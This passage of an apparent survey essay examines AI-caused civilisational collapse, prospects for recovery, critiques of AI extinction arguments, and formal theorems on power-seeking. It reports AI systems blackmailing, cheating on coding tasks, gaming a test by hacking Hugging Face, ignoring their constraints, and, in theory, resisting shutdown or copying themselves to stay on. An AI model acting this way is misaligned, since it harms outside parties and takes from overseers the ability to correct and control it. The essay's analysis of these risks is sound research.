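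Human judgement has prevented nuclear war before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. US warships were dropping depth charges nearby, and the crew did not know whether a world war had started. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait. If AI sped up such decisions, there might be no time for anyone to object.

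But Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. Civilisation could survive a disaster many times that size. They also point out that armies use AI mostly for tasks such as logistics and training, and that technical problems and political resistance could slow its spread to more dangerous tasks.

**Biological and cyber attacks.** Martin considers biological and cyber weapons the most worrying AI-assisted weapons in the near term, because they depend heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people already have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and expect AI to increase that number greatly. Very few people would want to cause a mass killing, but some would. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo,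 hoping to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person capable of an attack has an independent one-in-a-million chance of attempting one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is about 3 percent with 30,000 such people and about 95 percent with 3 million. Most attempts might fail, and better defences would reduce the damage from the rest, but wider access would make an attempt more likely even if people became no more violent.

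A pandemic could cause a collapse without damaging any buildings if too few people were well enough, or willing, to work. A cyberattack would probably kill far fewer people directly, but it could disable the services a society needs to deal with another disaster.

Essential services could also fail by accident. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, gives the example of a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and deliveries. A fault in one part could spread to the others. Separate AI systems could interact in ways that cause failures none of them would cause alone, and the danger grows when many organisations use similar technology.

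If three food distributors each have a 1 percent chance of a serious software failure in a given week, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in about one week in a million. If they all use the same software and it fails for all of them at once, they will fail together in about one week in a hundred. *Expert Assessment* adds that using AI to make a system more efficient can make it less resilient. For example, a distributor that used AI to keep almost no spare stock would save money, but would have little food to supply if its deliveries stopped.

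*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence. A country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. Even a country that won the race and built AI with the intended goals could suffer from misuse or an accumulation of smaller harms. The same type of disaster could also occur at several stages of AI development, so preventing it once might not be enough.

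A race could also lead to war. If leaders believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate everyone else, each may see a rival's progress as a reason to attack. Martin considers war the biggest of the threats he examines, because it is clear how war could cause enormous destruction and wars have happened many times before.

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds detail on how these causes could combine. *Expert Assessment* extends the concern from computer networks to farms and ecosystems, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that institutions sharing AI models or infrastructure may fail together. This work does not establish how likely a collapse is. There is much better evidence that AI could worsen particular disasters than that those disasters would combine to end civilisation everywhere.

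### Why survivors might rebuild

Historians use "collapse" to mean something much less final than the permanent, worldwide collapse discussed in this debate. Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. Such collapses are common, but civilisation has never permanently collapsed everywhere.

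A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives several examples of recovery. The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but Europe's population recovered within about two centuries. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of its buildings, yet the city regained its former population within a decade. Rome's population, however, did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

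These examples show that societies can recover from destruction and even mass death. They are weaker evidence about recovery from a global collapse, because Hiroshima was one city in a country that still had others, and other civilisations carried on when Rome fell. No known collapse has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population.

The most detailed attempt to go beyond such examples is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). She considers three disasters and asks whether a resulting collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation.

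| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that the 50 percent disaster would cause civilisation to collapse everywhere. If it did, food and other supplies would last billions of people for less than a year, and she expects many to die in violent competition for them. The supplies would then last the survivors one to ten years, a "grace period" in which they could learn to farm, fish or hunt. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the knowledge and resources they would need.

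Modern people might be bad at living without modern technology. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But survivors of a collapse would have books about many environments, as well as knives, lighters and other tools. Rodriguez checked a popular survival guide for the facts that several failed expeditions had lacked, and found almost all of them.

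The survivors would also be spread out, so a drought or disease that destroyed one group might not affect another. If n groups each have a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(extinction) = q<sup>n</sup>

If 800 groups of 10,000 people each had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is only about 1 in 3,000. This result depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. Adding a 5 percent chance of a single threat that killed every group would raise the chance of extinction to just over 5 percent, and no number of extra groups could bring it below 5 percent.

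Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step. She spent only a few hours on some parts and calls her estimates of the remaining supplies very rough. But her conclusion about survival is more convincing than a simple appeal to human resilience, because she shows how pessimistic someone would have to be to reject it. She does not assess whether survivors would remain technologically stagnant forever, and a world of a few million farmers who never regained advanced technology might still count as an unrecoverable collapse.

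Other writers are cautiously optimistic about rebuilding. Ladish (2020) expects a full recovery within a few decades to a couple of centuries, and thinks government action would help more than archives of useful information. A Happier World considers a disaster that kills 99 percent of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, machines to copy, and probably some engineers and chemists among them.

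Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but does not rule it out. In a comment on A Happier World's video, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Civilisation might recover its technology under rulers much worse than today's, so humanity could still permanently lose its potential.

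### What could prevent a recovery

People have already burned much of the easily accessible coal that the first industrial societies had. According to A Happier World, survivors might find renewable energy hard to recreate at first, and a population of 80 million would have great difficulty industrialising without accessible coal. This is a good reason to expect a slow recovery but a weaker reason to expect none, because survivors would start with refined metal in the ruins and knowledge that the first industrial societies lacked.

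Survivors of a collapse could learn from a book how a generator works, but they would still need people who could make the parts. They would have to pass on technical skills while spending most of their time growing food, and some of those skills would be useless until they had rebuilt other industries. If AI had taken over most engineering work before the collapse, fewer people would have the skills to pass on.

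A society that starts to rebuild might then suffer another shock, such as a war, a harvest failure or another pandemic. Ladish lists climate change, radioactive material and persistent pathogens among the things that could limit which technologies survivors could support. Rodriguez is unsure whether she has underestimated the number and severity of later shocks.

Unlike an asteroid, the AI systems involved in a collapse might remain a threat afterwards. Autonomous weapons or malicious software might keep attacking whatever people rebuilt. The same systems could also harm distant groups, so the groups' chances of recovery would no longer be independent, which would undermine one of the best reasons to expect some of them to recover. But AI systems need electricity and spare parts, so a collapse deep enough to stop people from rebuilding might also stop the machines. Systems that could maintain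 themselves indefinitely without people would be much more dangerous, but that would be closer to a takeover than to a collapse.

On the accumulative view, the damage that makes a catastrophe more likely could also make recovery less likely. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint afterwards gave a 1 percent risk of a permanent endpoint. If weaker institutions doubled the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent and cut the chance of avoiding those endpoints to 80 percent, the risk would rise to 4 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so analysts should not assume that the capacity to recover would be intact if prevention failed.

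### How to tell whether a society can still recover

Kasirzadeh leaves open which early signs would show that a system was close to losing the ability to correct itself. She suggests computer simulations and separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Nobody has yet shown that such methods could give reliable warning of a worldwide collapse.

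The invented power network suggests that the most useful thing to measure is how much capacity engineers restore between shocks, because each shock left the network nearly as strong as before. If real services took longer to recover from similar failures, or returned to a slightly lower level each time, that would be a reason for concern even if no failure was a disaster.

Tests could also show whether people could manage without AI. A hospital or power company could practise working with its AI systems switched off. If it managed this one year but not five years later, it would have lost a means of recovery without suffering any visible harm. Regulators could check whether several services depend on the same supplier for repairs, since each service's emergency plan might be sensible on its own but fail if they all needed help at once.

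Whether people were gaining or losing the ability to rebuild would be a better guide to a collapse's permanence than the number of deaths. A region with no electricity that trained more engineers every year might be closer to recovery than one that still had power but could no longer replace a transformer. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one left people with the knowledge and organisation they needed to rebuild. A long delay would not prove that a collapse was permanent either, as Rome's fourteen centuries show.

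## The case against expecting any of these outcomes

Many people think these outcomes are unlikely, for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. One group expects very capable AI but thinks ordinary institutions will keep it under control. Another doubts that today's methods will produce the kind of AI people fear. Other critics make no forecast, but object that nobody can test predictions of extinction, or that such predictions draw attention away from harms AI already causes.

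### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that people will stay in control, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think that AI changes the world only when people put it to use, and that this takes decades, which gives people many chances to correct mistakes.

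Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because they have to learn on roads where mistakes can kill people, so they can't practise as freely as a game-playing program.

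In medicine, the company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected in the tests were ones doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to remain slow to trust AI with such decisions.

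"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes intelligence from power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The paper argues that AI is another tool, so the useful comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a very capable AI would have to gain a great deal of power before people could lose control of it. They would therefore concentrate on keeping that power away from it, whereas people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody could do so and concentrate on giving it good goals. Engineers can give an AI access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

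Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI will have to prove itself in small jobs before anyone gives it large ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help people detect it.

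Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement could show that a war will never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their essay leaves out military AI, which is a large gap because an automated weapon starts out with the kind of power they want to keep away from AI.

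### Whether slow adoption would keep people safe

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. It argues that the boldest users of AI, not the most careful ones, determine how fast it is adopted. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT in a minute.

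The two sides disagree even about how widely AI is used today. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

Slow adoption in hospitals may not matter much, because the AI Futures scenario depends mainly on use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't need a hospital's approval to use AI for AI research. If that research sped up enormously, the fact that progress was still continuous would be little comfort. The AI Futures Project compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that AI's effects may arrive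 gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They say recursive self-improvement, where AI systems keep improving AI, would make it more likely that they are wrong, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two camps, the AI 2027 side expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

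By that test, the evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. People still supervised the work, so this falls well short of AI improving itself without help.

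*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* locates the risks of AI in its deployment, not its development. An incident in July 2026 does not fit that view well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents harmed an outside company before anyone had deployed them. Limiting what an AI can reach still looks sensible, but OpenAI had not managed to do it.

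Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests that used charitable gifts, since people often give to charity voluntarily, so the result doesn't strictly refute their prediction. But they had also said that AI would be easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and those fears now look better founded.

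### The intelligence explosion as a weak link

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the argument for existential risk from AI, and one of the main ideas he disputes is the intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process.

Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of the work in a research project instantly, but people still had to do the last tenth at their usual speed. The project would go ten times faster, and improving how the AI does its nine-tenths could not speed it up further. Bottlenecks like this can rule out an unlimited explosion in the pace of research, but a tenfold increase would still be enormous and could be dangerous.

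Thorstad's argument is a reason to doubt that superintelligence could arrive overnight. It is a weaker reason to think that AI will never far exceed human ability, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden leap. Anthropic's figures don't refute him, because AI could do a growing share of the research while each new discovery became harder to make.

### The charge that nobody can test the claim

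In a September 2026 report carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same report that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence may be fine in a casual debate, but he wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before governments legislate.

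Soares replies that the worry is about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop technology more advanced than nuclear weapons. This reply makes the problem Khlaaf describes worse. If the argument doesn't depend on any particular method of killing everyone, critics can't refute it by showing that one method would fail.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) develops the charge at length in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, because they work at the AI company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, critics say their work will destroy the world. They want a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence.

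Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of evidence that AI systems have "alien" drives. The evidence includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human and rare. They also argue that an AI's good behaviour shouldn't be dismissed because its developers trained it to seem friendly. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

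Whether the drives are human or alien matters less than they suggest. A person with superhuman abilities and a tendency to blackmail people would be dangerous too. The cookie example also relies on people's long experience with colleagues, almost none of whom are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences.

Barnett and colleagues have a better argument about evolution. Natural selection could shape human motives only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every number in an AI's network directly, so they think it more closely resembles how a brain learns. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very likely come to condemn it too. The argument weakens the book's main analogy, although an AI, unlike a child, doesn't start with a human brain.

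They also reject the claim that developers will get only one try. There is a large range between an AI that is powerless and one that could easily take over the world. They put Microsoft in the middle of that range because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a fix can work on every weak system and still fail on the first one strong enough to take over.

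The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. That looks closer to reward hacking, where an AI scores well in a way its designers did not intend, than to a plot to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. But their hopes depend on developers fixing problems faster than new ones appear, and Scripps News reports that OpenAI announced another batch of misalignment cases in September. In one of them, an unreleased model told itself to ignore its normal constraints.

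The prediction that AI will cause human extinction could be true even though nobody could observe the extinction and publish the result. Researchers can also test several of its premises, such as whether training produces goals that developers did not intend. The optimistic claim that trial and error will keep working up to superintelligence is also hard to test, because the failure that disproved it might be fatal. Untestability is therefore a stronger objection to MIRI's estimate of above 90 percent than to the view that extinction is a real possibility.

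### Whether present methods lead to the feared kind of AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, doubts that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system that learns mainly by predicting text will lack a good model of the physical world, and so will be poor at planning in it. If he is right, developing today's language models further may not produce the kind of AI that people fear.

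It would be rash to rest this argument on any particular thing that language models can't yet do, because they have passed many tests they once failed. LeCun objects to only one route to advanced AI. He wants to build machines that use a model of the world to plan how to achieve objectives, with further objectives built in as guardrails. Such a machine would be more like Omohundro's chess robot than a text predictor is, so its safety would depend on the guardrails.

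*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that an AI trained to imitate people would probably neither take control of humanity nor let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator would probably be a good one. Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments, most of which involve some process inside the imitator taking over its behaviour to pursue its own goals.

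In the online discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett agrees with its conclusion but finds its reasoning weak. He points out that no human has ever been able to take control of the world, so history provides little evidence of what people would do if they could. Another commenter replies that someone who received $10 million would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, provided they could get and spend it.

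Barnett seems right about control, but wanting to rule people is different from wanting them dead, so the argument from imitation is more convincing against extinction than against disempowerment. Barnett, one of the sharpest critics of the extinction argument, is much less sceptical about disempowerment. He thinks imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't have godlike powers, doubts that relying on an AI's weakness is a sound long-term strategy, and expects AI to pose a great risk to humanity in the long run.

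Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety covers only AIs that imitate people. They consider AI agents that plan over the long term a real extinction risk if developers train them to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents. Language models start by imitating human writing, but developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks whether or not a person would have done them the same way. The more of this training an AI receives, the less the argument applies to it. For the agents of 2026, the argument is more useful as advice about what to build than as a reason to expect safety.

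### Attention to present harms

In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar argue mainly that the fear of extinction draws attention from other priorities. They accept that a superintelligent AI could conceivably cause extinction, and they support some research into the possibility. But they consider it extremely unlikely, and don't want governments to give it the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war. Governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited time, so the four would rather they focus on mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

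The two aims can conflict. Limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to risk. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it makes preventing it more important than everything else. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to the many people who want to make extinction a priority because they think the risk is substantial.

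Richards and colleagues think extinction is unlikely mainly because AI depends on people to mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. They expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They say the threat would become more credible if the whole supply chain were automated, from mines to data centres, or if governments built autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. They call such developments "checkpoints", at which people could still intervene.

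One of their examples weakens their argument. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species die out, they describe how plants spread rapidly in the late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. If so, the plants killed as a side effect, just as Soares fears AI-run industry would.

Thorstad also thinks the fear of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that technology companies can appear responsible by talking about future catastrophes, which takes pressure off them to fix current problems. He says political leaders can use the same talk to distract voters from their own failures.

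Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into causal claims and find little evidence for most of them. For example, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear than the critics' claim that talk of extinction drove the enthusiasm. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

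They concede that some distraction is possible. A developer worried about current harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Their evidence can't show how much more attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Even if the fear of extinction were a serious distraction, it could still be justified. The attack on Hugging Face makes the two concerns harder to separate, because it harmed a company and may also be a warning about future loss of control.

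### Human mistakes and chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments. One is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted. On this view, society already has good reasons to guard against these failings, so it needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. For instance, a careful regulator who stopped a company from connecting AI to nuclear weapons would prevent a disaster without needing a theory of how AI might take over.

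It is hard to decide what counts as a human failing. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their work. A defender of the argument could say that failing to foresee this was itself a human failing, but almost any technological disaster would then count as one, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do. People might also need to study superintelligence to find out which mistakes matter most. Swoboda and colleagues add that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risks that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong, which gives little reason to trust human judgement.

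The remaining argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to destroy them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was more worried about people misusing it than about a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect people to try to switch it off, and could copy itself elsewhere or make essential services depend on it. Their reply only works against someone who accepts that a superintelligence might exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

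The psychologist Steven Pinker would intervene earlier. His solution to an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues consider this the most promising point at which to act, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they built it, and all of them would have to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. OpenAI did later pause the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in September 2026, but only after its agents had probed US government websites.

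## Whether advanced AI systems would seek control

Developers can refuse to build a dangerous AI only if they can identify it as dangerous. How dangerous an AI would be depends largely on whether a capable system with the wrong goals would try to take control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the hypothesis that it would. He suggests that an intelligent agent that plans strategically will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power, because power will help it achieve its objectives. Such an AI might resist engineers who try to shut it down, which a faulty reactor does not do.

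Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, with examples such as the chess robot, that instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to seek power. Later researchers have tried to prove it.

### What the mathematics proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of situations, called states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible over time.

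Suppose an AI can let someone switch it off for good, or it can go through a door to two connected rooms and settle in either. It cares only about where it ends up. The three possible endings have scores of 3, 2 and 1, which can go in six different orders:

| Score for being off | Score for room A | Score for room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
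| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go to room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go to room B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go to room A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go to room B |

Staying on is best in four of the six possible rankings of the three endings, because two of the endings are behind the door and the best one is therefore more likely to be there. The AI does not value survival for its own sake in any of these rankings. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the rankings.

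Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of all the options that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They also show that if an AI maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

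They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the AI's current state, V(s) is the most reward it could collect from there, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. E means the average over many possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an AI that is switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An AI in one of the two connected rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

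Real AI systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to a much wider class of decision-makers. The extended result requires only that changing a system's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes.

### What it leaves out about trained systems

The theorem counts reward functions, but developers do not choose them at random. A developer who wanted an AI to accept shutdown would choose one of the first two rows of the table, and the other four would not matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They only conjecture that optimal AIs would gather resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking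 policies would disempower anyone else.

A trained system might also pursue a goal other than the reward its developers used to train it. This is MIRI's main worry about training, and the theorem gives no way to predict that goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave and where it can only do something like count sheep. If Dreamland had nine states and the AI's only alternative was the two rooms, Dreamland would contain the best ending in nine-elevenths of the orders, or about 82 percent. By the theorem's reasoning, most AIs would go to Dreamland.

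If this result is right, there is an easy way to make AIs harmless. One could reply that a clever AI would see Dreamland as no better than being off, but that reply gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting AIs to avoid shutdown. The objection is serious because the number of states depends partly on how someone describes the world, so counting them can't establish how common AIs that avoid shutdown would be. An AI with an unintended goal could still have reason to avoid shutdown, since Omohundro's robot can't play chess when it is off.

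Thorstad also argues that the theorem does not address whether AIs would disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe depends on. The theorem is about AIs that keep their options open, and having more options would also help an AI that wanted to save the whales.

### What an agent with random goals would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He makes this assumption for the sake of argument, to see whether instrumental convergence would follow, and does not claim that real AIs will be like this.

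If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, it does not. She is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are. When she has more actions to choose from, or a series of choices to make, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An action with unpredictable results mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so it is less likely to be the best available. In one of his illustrations, Sia has a 38 percent chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions and a 29 percent chance of choosing the least predictable.
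- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between two prizes, but can first change her desires so that she will definitely pick the first. Changing them leaves one possible ending, while keeping them leaves two. The ending she likes best is therefore more likely to be one that she can reach by keeping them.

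These biases are not the same as a desire for survival or resources. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again, so her bias towards having more choices later makes her much more likely to play. Killing everyone might reduce her choices, because other agents keep forcing her to make new decisions.

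Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". He argues that, for most of the goals on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent, is no more likely to pursue that goal than not. The biases he does find in Sia's choices at best weakly support the conclusion that superintelligence is likely to lead to existential catastrophe, and they don't on their own support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He thinks researchers need to study what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

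Of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds keeping one's desires the most plausible. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims could be true, because Gallow says only that random desires will often favour keeping them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. He also gives an agent random goals, and he defines power as the range of outcomes the agent can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If a position increases the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a living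 agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one-third chance. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-sixth chance.

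| What the agent wants | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get one wonderful outcome | 33% | 50% |

The first agent would choose A and the second would choose B, so nobody can tell which position an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that it may be of limited use for prediction. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so no other position could be better for it. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, the claim may not help much in predicting what an AI will do. Tarsney does not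 argue that real AIs will have random goals or that alignment is hard. He also leaves open when one agent's gain in power has to be another's loss.

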